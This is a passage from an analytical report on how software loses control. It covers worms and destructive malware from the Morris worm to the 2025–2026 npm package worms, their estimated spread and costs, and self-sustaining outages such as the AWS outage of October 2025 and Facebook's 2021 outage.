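Seeley recorded how the worm affected his department's main computer after arriving at 8:49 p.m. Pacific time. The machine's load, a measure of how many jobs were waiting to run, was normally between 0.5 and 2 at that hour. By 10:01 it had reached 16, and five minutes later the computer hit its limit of 100 active processes and became unusable. Filling it through the one-in-seven rule alone would have taken about 700 attempts in 77 minutes, or nine a minute. The true number was probably lower, because copies that had lost the draw were still running. An administrator killed the worms at 10:20, but within about 20 minutes new ones had driven the load to 27, and he shut the computer down. Later that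 evening the load reached 37 even though he was continuously killing worms.

### A warning that arrived too late

Morris soon saw that the worm was spreading much faster than he had expected. He could not command it to stop because, as Orman notes, it had no point of control and its copies received no information from one another. He could only tell other people how to stop it, so he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent out an anonymous message with instructions for killing the worm and preventing reinfection.

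The message with instructions for stopping the worm went to a mailing list at 12:34 a.m. Pacific time, less than seven hours after the first known traces of the worm. It got stuck at a gateway that administrators had shut down to fight the worm, and took almost two days to arrive. The Second Circuit instead attributed the delay to a clogged network route. Either way, the disruption caused by the worm delayed the message.

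The warning might have helped considerably if it had arrived on time. It briefly described a flaw that the worm was exploiting in a program for looking up users. A student at Berkeley worked out the same thing at about 5 a.m., but his report took 12 hours to reach the person who needed it. Berkeley did not publish a repair until 7:18 that evening, nearly 19 hours after the warning was sent. Even if the warning had arrived promptly, administrators might have distrusted it because it came from an anonymous sender in the middle of an attack, and many would have needed help to act on it.

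A jury convicted Morris of a federal computer crime, and the judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal he argued that prosecutors should have had to prove he meant to cause damage. The Second Circuit disagreed, ruling that prosecutors had to prove only that he had intentionally accessed computers without authorisation.

### How many computers did the Morris worm infect?

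Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), investigated the Morris worm of 1988 and found that nobody had officially counted the infected computers. Most accounts, including Tom's Hardware's recent *On this day in 1988 the Morris worm slithered out*, put the number at 6,000, or 10 per cent of the internet. The GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) traced that figure to press reports. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology had estimated that the worm infected a tenth of its own computers, and someone had apparently applied that fraction to the roughly 60,000 computers on the whole internet.

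This estimate holds only if MIT was typical, and the GAO noted that the proportion of vulnerable computers varied between sites. The worm could infect only two makes of machine, running certain versions of the Unix operating system. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the internet thought 1,000 to 3,000 infections more likely, or about 2 to 5 per cent, but his survey depended on who answered. Orman later estimated that the worm infected at least one computer in 20. One in 20 is about 3,000 computers, the top of the Harvard researcher's range.

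The evidence doesn't narrow the number of infected machines much beyond a range of 1,000 to 6,000. Estimates of the cost are even looser. The same Harvard researcher put it between $100,000 and $10 million. This uncertainty doesn't affect the explanation of how Morris lost control, which rests on the program's code and on records such as Utah's. There is no exact count partly because worms copy themselves onto machines whose owners report to nobody in particular, and at the time no organisation was responsible for the internet as a whole.

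### Welchia, a worm meant as a repair

Welchia, which appeared in August 2003, was written to remove another worm, Blaster. It entered computers through the flaw that Blaster used, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. But it also searched for more computers to enter, and the traffic from that search jammed networks.

The worm's helpful purpose did not make it easier to control. A repairing worm has to spread at least as fast as a harmful one to overtake it, so it needs the same aggressive searching that congests networks. Every computer it repairs also becomes another source of traffic. A central patching service can slow down when a network is overloaded, but a worm's copies can do so only if its author built in a way for them to detect the overload or receive an order. The computers' owners also could not refuse the repair or choose when it happened.

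### What ends an outbreak?

A worm stops spreading when it runs out of vulnerable computers, when the network can no longer carry its traffic, or when people patch or disconnect enough machines. The growth equation can include the human response with one more term:

dN/dt = r N (1 − N/K) − g N

Here g is the fraction of infected computers that people clean or disconnect per second. Early in an outbreak, when N is tiny compared with K, the number of infections falls only if g is larger than r, so people have to clean or disconnect the average infected computer before it infects another. They had about 53 minutes to do this with Code Red and 12 seconds with Slammer. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against worms like Slammer would have to be automatic.

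Growth ends without any human effort at saturation, when N reaches K, but by then the worm has infected every computer it can, and saturation cleans none of them. Slammer's copies kept flooding networks after they had run out of new victims. Moore and colleagues warned that a more sophisticated worm might instead stop transmitting at this point and lie dormant on the 75,000 infected computers. They thought that if Slammer had spread for only 10 minutes and then stopped transmitting, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and many of the infected computers might never have been found.

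Congestion lowers r, as it did with Slammer after three minutes. But it is a poor defence because it is often the main harm, and it also slows the people fighting the worm. For example, it delayed Morris's warning.

Patching lowers K, the number of vulnerable computers. If a worm searches at random, patching also lowers its growth rate r, because fewer attempts find a victim. For such a worm, r = sK/A, where s is the number of attempts each copy makes per second and A is the number of possible internet addresses, about 4.3 billion when Slammer spread. Slammer's 4,000 attempts per second and 75,000 victims give an r of 0.07, reasonably close to the 0.0815 implied by the measured doubling time. About 88,000 vulnerable computers would make the two values match, which is plausible because 75,000 was a lower bound.

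A researcher had discovered the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft had released a patch before the flaw became public. If three-quarters of the owners who had not installed the patch had done so before the outbreak, Slammer would have had a quarter as many victims, and its doubling time would have quadrupled to 34 seconds. Even then, according to the equation, it would have infected 90 per cent of the remaining vulnerable computers in about 10 minutes, too quickly for people to halt the spread.

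Patching during an outbreak can work against a slower worm. Berkeley distributed its first repair for the Morris worm before 3 a.m. on the night of the release, and most sites were clear by the evening of Friday 4 November, about two days after the worm appeared. The repairs were essential because restarting a computer removed only the copies running on it, and new copies could overload an unpatched computer again within minutes.

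Disconnecting a computer protects it immediately, even if no one understands how the worm works. Many sites did this in 1988, often leaving one or two machines online to follow events. The GAO found that this was effective in the short run but slowed the distribution of repairs, which travelled over the same network. Administrators facing Slammer could instead block only the type of traffic it used. Little other important traffic was of that type, so the filters reduced congestion with almost no disruption. Moore and colleagues noted that if the worm had used the channel that carries web pages, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm.

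## Why do cyberattacks spread beyond their intended targets?

Unlike Robert Morris, who did not want his worm to harm anyone, people who write code as a weapon intend harm, usually to a particular victim. Their attacks can spread further because code that can copy itself into the victim's network can often copy itself out again. An attacker can lose control of where the code spreads, what it does on the computers it reaches, and whether anyone can recall it. It is possible to lose one kind of control and keep the others. A program may reach thousands of computers by mistake without harming them, or it may stay inside one company and destroy more than its makers wanted.

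### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a worm discovered in June 2010, sabotaged industrial equipment. Many analysts suspect its target was the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. The computers that program such equipment often have no internet connection, so the worm spread through local networks and on USB sticks until it reached one. The security company Symantec wrote in its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) that the attackers may have needed to spread the worm this way to reach their target, and may have accepted that it would infect other computers too.

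By 29 September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran, and had seen infections in more than 155 countries. The true number was probably higher, because Symantec could count only computers that contacted the worm's control servers. New reports from Iran stopped on 22 August, most likely because Iran had blocked those connections.

Each copy of Stuxnet kept a list of the computers it had passed through. Symantec used the lists in 3,280 samples to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten starting points in five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The worm had spread beyond these organisations through their dealings with partner organisations.

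Stuxnet's makers probably could not have predicted how far any one release would spread. The March 2010 version accounted for 69 per cent of the traced infections, while an almost identical version released in April, partly against the same organisation, spread much less. Symantec suggests that the March version may have started in a department with looser security, although the difference may only reflect which samples researchers recovered.

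Stuxnet's makers had much better control over what the worm did than over where it spread. *A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage and Propagation* (Raymond, Conti and colleagues, 2013) describes the checks the worm made before interfering with any equipment. It looked for one of two Siemens controllers, connected to devices that set the speed of motors. The devices had to come from one of two manufacturers, one Iranian and one Finnish, and there had to be at least 33 of them in one arrangement or six groups of 164 in another. Few sites other than the target would have matched. At sites that didn't match, Stuxnet did nothing to the equipment, and the harm was mostly the work of removing the worm.

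The makers could also update the worm after releasing it. According to the security writer Schneier, it took new instructions from two control servers, and when two copies came into contact, the older one updated itself from the newer. The Iranian block would have cut many copies off from the servers. Stuxnet also had an expiry date, 24 June 2012, when it would stop spreading and delete itself. The expiry needed only a computer with the right date, not a connection, but the date was two years after the worm's discovery.

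Raymond and colleagues say that two further limits failed. Stuxnet should have deleted itself from a USB stick after three infections and from a computer after 21 days, and they blame the failure of these limits for its spread to other countries. Symantec's account implies that the USB limit did work, since it cites the limit as one reason the chains of infection in its data have few branches. But Symantec considers missing samples the more important reason, so its data cannot show whether the limit worked. If the limits did fail, Stuxnet's makers repeated Morris's mistake of relying on an untested safeguard, but the equipment check still contained the harm.

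Nobody has a good estimate of the losses from Stuxnet. Iran Times reported that international inspectors found in late 2009 that Natanz had stopped using 1,000 centrifuges. That was presumably the damage the attackers wanted, though the link to Stuxnet is inferred from the timing. Symantec counted infections outside Iran, but not the cost or time of cleaning them up.

### WannaCry

WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts a computer's files and demands payment to unlock them. It began spreading on Friday 12 May 2017, using a tool called EternalBlue to enter Windows computers. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published the tool a month earlier. The group claimed to have taken its collection of tools from hackers linked to the US National Security Agency (EuRepoC, 2023). The agency had lost control of its own code in the third sense, because it couldn't recall a tool that anyone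 could download.

The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) into WannaCry's effects on the National Health Service (NHS) in England says that the attack affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. WannaCry could infect any vulnerable computer. It was not aimed specifically at the NHS and does not seem to have had a specific target.

A researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped most of the damage that same evening by registering a web address. Each new copy of the worm tried to contact this address and shut down if it got an answer, but nobody had owned the address until then. Business Matters reports that Hutchins had not realised that registering it would stop the worm. His kill switch worked on copies worldwide and needed no access to the attackers' computers. But it could not unlock files that WannaCry had already encrypted or help computers that could not reach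 the address. An attacker could also release a new version without the check.

The WannaCry attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. *Cyber attack hit more than a third of trusts*, from the health service's finance association (HFMA), gives a figure of 81 trusts, plus 603 other infected organisations, 595 of them GP practices. The NHS recorded 6,912 cancelled appointments, but Infosecurity Magazine's *NHS and Government to Blame for WannaCry, Says NAO* gives an estimated total of about 19,000. At least 139 people with suspected cancer had urgent referrals cancelled. Staff worked through the weekend to restore systems and prevent new infections on Monday. It was lucky that the attack came on a Friday, because most GP practices close at weekends.

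No NHS organisation paid the WannaCry ransom, and the National Audit Office found that the Department of Health did not know what the disruption had cost. Estimates of the worldwide cost are very rough. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) cites a figure of more than $14 billion for WannaCry and NotPetya together. Subtracting the commonly cited $10 billion for NotPetya leaves about $4 billion for WannaCry, but both numbers are uncertain.

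### NotPetya

NotPetya, which also used EternalBlue, struck on 27 June 2017, the eve of Ukraine's Constitution Day. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NotPetya*, it entered through software that companies in Ukraine needed to file their taxes. Foreign firms with Ukrainian offices ran this software too, on networks that connected those offices to the rest of the company, so the attack had a direct route to countries such as Denmark and the United States.

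NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but it encrypted files irreversibly, so paying could not recover them. Minárik, in *NotPetya (2017)*, notes that the method of collecting ransom was crude compared with the rest of the operation and had brought in only about $10,000 by 4 July. The demand was probably a cover for destroying data. In February 2018 the British and American governments blamed the Russian military (Axios, *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation*, 2018). Russia denied responsibility and, according to Fortune (2018), pointed to infected computers in its own country.

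Cyber Security Hub's *NotPetya Costs Merck, FedEx, Maersk $800M* reports that the attack infected 12,500 machines in Ukraine and reached 64 other countries. The figure for Ukraine must be far too low, because the Danish shipping company Maersk alone replaced tens of thousands of computers and servers, and the security firm ESET located about three-quarters of all infections in Ukraine. Such early counts probably covered only the machines that a security company could observe.

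Maersk expected to lose $200 million to $300 million and said its business volumes had suffered for a couple of weeks in July. Those weeks are a better guide to recovery time than the date the malware stopped spreading, because a company still has to rebuild its wiped computers.

The total of $10 billion is much less certain. It usually appears as a White House estimate, but the public statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Says Russia to Blame for Last June’s NotPetya Cyber Attack* (2018) says only "billions of dollars". Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker, tried to trace the losses in an article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, a forum for research on unconventional conflict, and could account for just $4.9 billion:

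| Victim | Traced loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Merck, a drug company | $1.7 billion | Insurance data |
| Saint-Gobain, Mondelez, Reckitt Benckiser, Nuance and others | $1.3 billion | Insurance data |
| FedEx, through its subsidiary TNT | $1 billion | Public loss figures |
| Ukraine | Up to $560 million | Estimate |
| Maersk | $300 million | Public loss figures |

Even these numbers are uncertain. The headline in Cyber Security Hub put the cost to Merck, FedEx and Maersk at $800 million, whereas the table puts it at about $3 billion. Merck disclosed an impact of only $260 million, presumably after insurance. Johansmeyer assumes that companies without published losses lost little, since large listed firms must report serious losses. If he is right, the missing half of the $10 billion is hard to explain. But private firms and public bodies had less reason to publish their losses.

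Most of the financial damage fell outside Ukraine, the intended target. For every dollar that Ukraine lost, the rest of the world lost nearly $8 if only traced losses are counted, and about $17 if the total was $10 billion. Axios quotes ESET as saying that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine. This can't refer to money if Ukraine lost at most $560 million, so it probably refers to infections. A dollar total gives more weight to rich, insured companies than to Ukrainian ministries, and it barely reflects some harms, such as the attack taking Chernobyl's radiation monitoring system offline.

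Johansmeyer puts Russia's own losses at perhaps $245 million, nearly half of Ukraine's. He took the share of revenue that Merck and Maersk had lost and applied it to the oil company Rosneft and the bank Sberbank. Because the two Russian companies had kept operating, he cut the result to a fifth, then scaled it up to cover other Russian victims. He admits that the choice of a fifth is arbitrary. The estimate shows only that a loss of this size is plausible.

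He concludes that governments worry too much about their own cyberattacks rebounding on them, because even this one cost Russia a tiny part of its national income. That may be true for the attacker, but it is less reassuring for bystanders, who bore most of the losses, and a single attack is weak evidence of how bad the worst one could be.

### Did NotPetya's makers lose control of it?

Nobody could undo the damage once NotPetya had destroyed the files. Whether its makers lost control also depends on whether they wanted the program to stay in Ukraine, which they have not said. An article in The Cipher Brief describes an attack on Ukraine that "spread out of control". The American government, in a statement quoted in the article, called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate", which suggests that the attackers knew of the danger to others and went ahead.

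The best evidence of whether NotPetya's makers expected it to spread abroad would come from inside the operation. They cannot have been completely surprised if they had forecast foreign infections or tested the program on a network with foreign branches. Their messages from the first few hours would show whether anyone tried to stop it. Morris and his friend sent out instructions for killing his worm, but no similar warning from NotPetya's makers is publicly known.

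The code offers weaker evidence. A limit that broke would point to an accident, as with Morris's check for existing copies, while the absence of any limit suggests that NotPetya's makers did not care enough to include one. They could have used a filter to spare Russia, or to attack only computers in Ukraine. Raymond and colleagues describe such a filter in Conficker, a worm from 2008 whose first version would not infect a computer with a Ukrainian keyboard layout or internet address. But avoiding Russian computers would have pointed to NotPetya's makers, and Russia did later cite its infected computers in its denial. The harm to Russian companies therefore makes a deliberate attack on the whole world less likely, but is consistent with either an accident or indifference.

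In *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer (2021) argues that cyberattacks can spread against their makers' wishes because speed, intensity and control work against one another. An attacker who hurries has less time to study the target, so the effects are likely to be weaker or harder to control. By his count, NotPetya took six months to prepare and Stuxnet took five years. He compared NotPetya with four other operations in Ukraine that governments or researchers have attributed to Russian-sponsored groups. BadRabbit, another 2017 attack, took 12 months to prepare and did not spread out of control, but it also did much less damage.

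BadRabbit is also evidence about intent. If it took 12 months to develop, its makers started before NotPetya's release. Russian-sponsored groups could apparently control how far their malware spread at the time, if they were willing to wait and accept a smaller effect. But BadRabbit's makers may have added the controls after seeing what NotPetya did, and they may not have been the people who made NotPetya.

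Maschmeyer's five cases are too few to establish a general law, and he rated their intensity and control himself. Healey (2022) objects that the argument ignores several important factors. Maschmeyer also found that only NotPetya had a measurable effect on the balance of power, and that the other four achieved almost nothing. Even if his theory is wrong, an attacker who reached the same conclusion might accept poor control, particularly as the victims outside Ukraine made no significant public response.

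On the available evidence, the attackers' indifference explains the spread better than a simple accident does. They chose a route that led into multinational companies and released a destructive program with no publicly known way to recall it. They may still have been surprised by how far it spread.

Whether attackers lost control of their malware or never had it hardly matters to bystanders. Herpig (2025), in *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations*, treats "lacking or losing operational control" as a single warning sign of irresponsible conduct. The difference matters more in law, where what the attacker expected can be decisive. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish military from civilian targets. *Scenario 28*, a hypothetical case from the NATO-affiliated research centre CCDCOE, concerns military hackers who restrict their malware to keep it from activating on civilian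 computers but still expect a moderate chance that it will. Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano, in *Limiting Viral Spread* (2021), point out that the letter of the laws of war does not cover operations like NotPetya, which have so far fallen below the threshold of a use of force.

### Shai-Hulud and the package worms of 2025 and 2026

The latest series of worms spreads through packages of ready-made code, which programmers download from public stores such as npm, which serves the programming language JavaScript. Most packages depend on others. Shai-Hulud, which researchers first observed in September 2025, hides in these packages. When a developer installs an infected one, the worm steals the developer's passwords and access keys. If these allow the developer to publish packages, the worm uses them to publish infected versions, then repeats the process with people who install those.

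The first wave of Shai-Hulud malware affected about 187 packages, according to PCrisk's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Marks New Era In Supply Chain Attacks*, a secondary source. A second wave in November reached almost 500, and CyberScoop reported that it exposed more than 26,000 code repositories in less than 24 hours. SiliconANGLE's *New Shai Hulud 3.0 malware variant raises fresh supply chain security concerns* (2025) reported a third variant on 30 December.

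The attacks continued in 2026. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists two campaigns in April, two waves in May and an attack on 1 June that infected at least 32 packages published under a name belonging to the software company Red Hat. On 11 May the attackers hijacked a project's legitimate release process, so the infected packages came from the usual source. Akamai, a security company, reported that the worm's source code was made public the next day.

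Anyone can now make a variant of the worm. Unit 42 says copycats have made it harder to tell which attacks come from TeamPCP, the group it holds responsible for the waves in May. A later variant, ChainDrop, infected at least 868 npm packages across 1,381 versions. TechRadar apparently counted versions as packages in its headline, *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*.

These worms have no single target. Any developer who installs an infected package becomes a victim, and the users of whatever they build may too. The attacks are in one way easier to contain than Slammer was, because the company that runs the store can withdraw an infected package for everyone. But ChainDrop also puts the credentials it steals in a public repository, where other criminals can find them, and even the attackers can't take them back. After removing the package, administrators still have to treat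 an affected computer as compromised and replace every credential the worm could have read.

The published counts measure how far the worms spread, not how much harm they did. An infected package may have a handful of users or millions, and an exposed key may go unused, so the counts can't be used to estimate losses as has been done for NotPetya.

### Design choices that limited harm

The attacks differed mainly in what their makers had built in before release:

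| Attack | Limit on spread | Limit on effect | Means of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Copy limits that may have failed | Acted only on matching equipment | Control servers, and an expiry date |
| WannaCry | None by target | None by target | A web address that anyone could register |
| NotPetya | Entered through Ukrainian software, with no known filter afterwards | None by country | None publicly known |
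| Shai-Hulud | Needs a developer's publishing rights | None by target | The store can withdraw packages but not stolen credentials |

Stuxnet's equipment check did the most to protect bystanders. It worked without a network connection and before any damage was done, so it didn't matter how quickly people noticed the spread. But it required detailed knowledge of the target. Symantec thought the attackers would have needed the plant's design documents and a copy of its equipment for testing. Even a good check may miss what else depends on a computer. Raymond and colleagues give the example of malware meant to shut down a munitions factory that accidentally shuts down a hospital's power control system.

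An expiry date limits how long a worm survives, which helps only if the harm builds up over time. Welchia, the worm that tried to repair computers, was due to stop on 1 January 2004, more than four months after it began jamming networks. Even a one-week expiry date would have done little against NotPetya, which destroyed files soon after it arrived.

A remote command to delete the program can work sooner, but only on copies that can still receive it. Flame, a spying program that researchers identified in 2012, could receive a command from its control servers to wipe itself from an infected computer. The makers of such a program can remove it from a computer infected by mistake if they notice the mistake and the victim hasn't disconnected the computer. WannaCry's web address had the advantage that anyone could use it to stop the program, but an attacker might not want to include one for the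 same reason.

A limit on copying, like Morris's one-in-seven rule, can slow a program's spread without stopping it. The Melissa virus of 1999 sent itself to at most 50 people in a victim's address book. If all 50 had opened it and each had 50 new contacts, it would have reached 2,500 people in the second round and 125,000 in the third. Even if Stuxnet's limit of three infections per USB stick had worked, the number of infections could have kept growing.

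Attackers can avoid much of the unintended spread by using malware that doesn't spread by itself. Raymond and colleagues note that by the late 2000s some groups were doing this, sending emails to chosen victims and installing the malware only on their computers. This method was more precise, but someone had to open the file or click on the link, and a suspicious recipient might expose the attack. An attacker who wants to reach thousands of computers quickly has a reason to choose a worm instead.

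Someone who obtains a piece of malware's code can remove limits such as an expiry date or a target check, and the original maker can't stop them. ESET gives this loss of control as a reason to avoid using malware even for defence. EternalBlue was used in the attack on Ukraine less than three months after it leaked publicly.

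## Why does stopping a system sometimes fail to end the damage?

When Marcus Hutchins registered WannaCry's web address, he stopped most new infections, but files that were already locked stayed locked. Harm from ordinary software failures, where there was no attack, also sometimes continues after operators find and remove the cause. A failure can sustain itself after its cause is gone, and the tools needed to repair it may depend on the system that failed. The damage may also be on machines that nobody can reach over a network, so someone has to visit each one.

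The damage formula assumes that harm ends when someone acts. In these cases, the harm continues through the recovery, which can take much longer than noticing, deciding and acting combined.

### Failures that sustain themselves

A failure is metastable if it continues after the event that triggered it has ended. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) sets out a framework for such failures in services that run across many computers. It reports that these failures are much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict.

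*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) develops the framework further by describing three states of a service. A service is stable if its load is low enough for it to recover from any temporary overload by itself. It is vulnerable if it can handle its normal load but a trigger, such as a burst of traffic or a faulty update, could push it into lasting failure. It is metastable if a feedback loop keeps it overloaded, so that it does almost no useful work.

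The most common loop involves retries. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and its users send 700. If a user's program gets no answer within a second, it tries again, making at most three attempts. Another job on the same computers then slows the service to 600 requests a second, so a backlog grows by 100 requests a second. If the slowdown ends after five seconds, 500 requests are waiting. Back at full speed, the service clears them in under two seconds because it can handle 300 more requests a second than its users send.

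A ten-second slowdown, by contrast, leaves the service overloaded even after it returns to full speed. After about six seconds, new requests have to wait more than a second, so the users' programs give up and try again. Those attempts also fail, and soon each request produces three attempts, which raises demand from 700 a second to 2,100. By the time the service returns to full speed, it has a backlog of about 4,500 attempts, which grows by another 1,100 every second. The service answers 1,000 attempts a second, but each answer arrives after the user's program has given up, so the retries continue and demand stays at 2,100 a second.

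This example is adapted from one in Huang and colleagues' conference slides. In their version, retries only double the demand, to 1,400, which is still enough to overload a service with a capacity of 1,000.

To end the failure, operators can turn some users away. While every attempt fails, demand is three times the user load. The backlog therefore shrinks only if three times the user load is less than 1,000, which means fewer than about 333 user requests a second:

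| User requests per second | Demand while every attempt fails | Change in backlog per second |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 2,100 | +1,100 |
| 400 | 1,200 | +200 |
| 333 | about 1,000 | about 0 |
| 300 | 900 | −100 |
| 100 | 300 | −700 |

So a service that ran well at 700 requests a second cannot recover from a backlog at 700, or even at 400. Once operators have cleared the backlog, they can restore the full 700, because answers arrive in time again and clients stop retrying.

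Engineers usually need to cut the load well below 333 user requests a second. If the failure has lasted ten minutes and the queue has no size limit, about 660,000 attempts are waiting. At 300 user requests a second, it would take nearly two hours before answers arrived within a second again, compared with about 16 minutes at 100. Engineers often restart the service because that can discard the whole queue at once.

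Huang and colleagues give a general formula for the safe load:

stable load = normal capacity / (w_L × w_C)

Here w_L is the largest factor by which the feedback loop can multiply the work, and w_C is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. In the example, w_L is 3 and w_C is 1, so the safe load is 333. If the loop also halved the service's capacity, w_C would be 2 and the safe load would fall to 167. If programs could retry without limit, w_L would be infinite and no load would be safe.

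The formula covers the worst case, so a service may sometimes recover at a higher load. In the example, the worst case arises because the service spends all its time on attempts that have already expired. If it answered new requests first, it could answer all 700 in time and the retries would stop. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping retries in a separate queue and giving priority to first attempts, which could prevent the failure without turning anyone away.

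Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that metastable failures come from parts that each behave sensibly on their own. It is reasonable to retry a lost message and to work through a backlog, but together these responses keep the service overloaded. They also argue that not all metastable failures are overload. One such failure on a large gaming platform made the number of active servers swing up and down.

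### How often do metastable failures happen?

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures, though some reports lacked the detail to show that the failure was more than plausibly metastable. They added another from inside Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and engineers directly reduced the load in more than 55 per cent. Outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours, but one at IBM lasted just over three days. By their count, metastable failures caused at least four of the 15 major outages in a decade at Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power and storage.

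Companies mostly publish reports on serious incidents, so these numbers are of little use for estimating how often small metastable failures occur. But they suggest that a rare type of failure accounts for a notable share of the worst outages.

The Twitter case involved garbage collection, the automatic clearing of memory that a program no longer needs. During a test at peak load, requests piled up and filled the memory. Clearing it took processing time away from the requests, so more of them piled up. Operators returned the load to its level before the test, but the share of successful requests kept falling. The service recovered only after they restarted it.

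Small differences can decide whether a service recovers. Huang and colleagues ran a MongoDB database at about 6,200 requests a second and cut its main server's processing power by 80 per cent for ten seconds. The database did not recover during a run of more than eight minutes. Retries raised demand to about 20,000 attempts a second, while successful requests fell to about 600. The database recovered by itself when the cut lasted nine seconds, or was 78 per cent instead of 80. It also recovered from the full ten-second cut when its normal load was about 30 per cent lower.

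Operators could avoid the danger by always running below the stable load, but this is expensive. The service in the example would have to leave two-thirds of its capacity idle. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache (a store of recent answers) answers 90 per cent of requests, the same database can support 3,000 a second. The cache saves a great deal of money, but if it fails, all 3,000 requests reach the database.

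Engineers who don't recognise the feedback loop may also strengthen it. After a retry storm in April 2013, Spotify's engineers added detailed logging to failed requests to study the cause. In another storm that June, the logging added work to each retry and worsened the overload. Testing is unlikely to find every such weakness in advance. *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, by Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, points out that there are too many combinations of settings and conditions to try, and proposes narrowing them down first with mathematical models and simulations.

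### The AWS outage of October 2025

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, AWS's DynamoDB database became unreachable in its Northern Virginia region. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025) traces the outage to software that maintains DynamoDB's entries in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory. A program called the Planner regularly produces plans listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply these plans independently, so the others can continue if one fails.

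That night one Enactor was unusually slow. Before it began, it had checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main entry, a second Enactor had applied a much newer plan and begun deleting old ones. The slow Enactor overwrote the new plan with its old one, which the second Enactor then deleted as out of date. The deletion removed every address from the entry and left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so people had to correct it by hand.

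Engineers identified the DNS problem by 12:38 a.m. and restored the entries by 2:25. Customers could connect to DynamoDB again by 2:40, but another failure was beginning in EC2, the service that runs virtual machines for customers. A program called the DropletWorkflow Manager holds a lease on each of EC2's physical servers and keeps it by checking the server every few minutes. EC2 can't start a new virtual machine on a server without a lease. The checks depended on DynamoDB, so they had been failing and leases had been expiring for more than two and a half hours.

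Once DynamoDB was back, the manager tried to renew leases across the whole region. It had so many servers to cover that its attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added more work to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. After trying several remedies, engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting the manager's computers at 4:14 a.m., which emptied the queues. By 5:28 the manager had leases on all the servers.

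This fits the definition of a metastable failure, though AWS does not describe it as one. The trigger had ended at 2:25, but the manager could not make progress until the engineers reduced its load.

Recovery took hours more, partly because another program had a large backlog of network settings to send to new virtual machines and did not catch up until 10:36. Meanwhile, some new machines went into service before their settings arrived and failed automatic health checks. In response, AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic among machines, repeatedly removed healthy equipment and returned it when the next check succeeded. This switching also overloaded the health-check system, until engineers turned off part of the automation at 9:36.

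EC2 fully recovered at 1:50 p.m., after about 14 hours of disruption. More than 11 of those hours came after engineers had repaired the DNS entries. Virtual machines that were already running when the outage began kept working normally, so the long recovery mainly hurt customers who needed new ones.

### When the repair tools fail too

AWS's engineers also had to repair some of their own tools before they could repair DynamoDB. Temporary fixes had restored key internal tools by 1:15 a.m., nearly an hour and a half into the outage, which allowed the rest of the recovery to proceed. Customers also had trouble asking for help. AWS's support site switched to another region as planned, but a program that supplied account details was returning invalid responses, which locked out legitimate users. The site could bypass that program if its responses failed, but not if they were invalid.

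An earlier outage, at AWS in December 2021, exposed a similar dependence. AWS's monitoring, internal DNS and authorisation services shared an internal network (AWS, 2021). When such a network has trouble, engineers can lose the information they need to find the cause.

Facebook had lost far more of its tools two months earlier. On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. Facebook's infrastructure chief, Santosh Janardhan, wrote the next day in *More details about the October 4 outage* that engineers doing routine maintenance had issued a command to assess the capacity of the network connecting the company's data centres. The command disconnected all the data centres. A checking tool should have blocked it but had a bug.

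An automatic precaution then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers were designed to stop announcing their location to the internet if they could not reach the data centres, because this normally meant that their own connection was faulty. This time they all lost contact at once and stopped announcing their location, so no one outside could find them even though they still worked.

Engineers could not reach the data centres remotely because the network was down, and many of their internal tools did not work without DNS. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, but strict security, meant to keep intruders out, lengthened the correction time by making them hard to enter. The equipment was also hard to alter, even for someone standing next to it.

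After restoring the network, Facebook's engineers brought services back gradually, because a sudden return of traffic might have caused a second outage. The data centres had been using tens of megawatts less power than usual, and reversing that drop all at once could have endangered equipment ranging from electrical systems to caches. The engineers drew on drills in which they had practised recovering from large failures.

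### Damage that nobody can undo remotely

The security company CrowdStrike kept control of the system that distributed its faulty update, but this did not help most of the computers that had already crashed. CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that monitors business computers for attacks. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a routine update to Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 to collect data on possible new attack methods. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that the update triggered a logic error that crashed the operating system.

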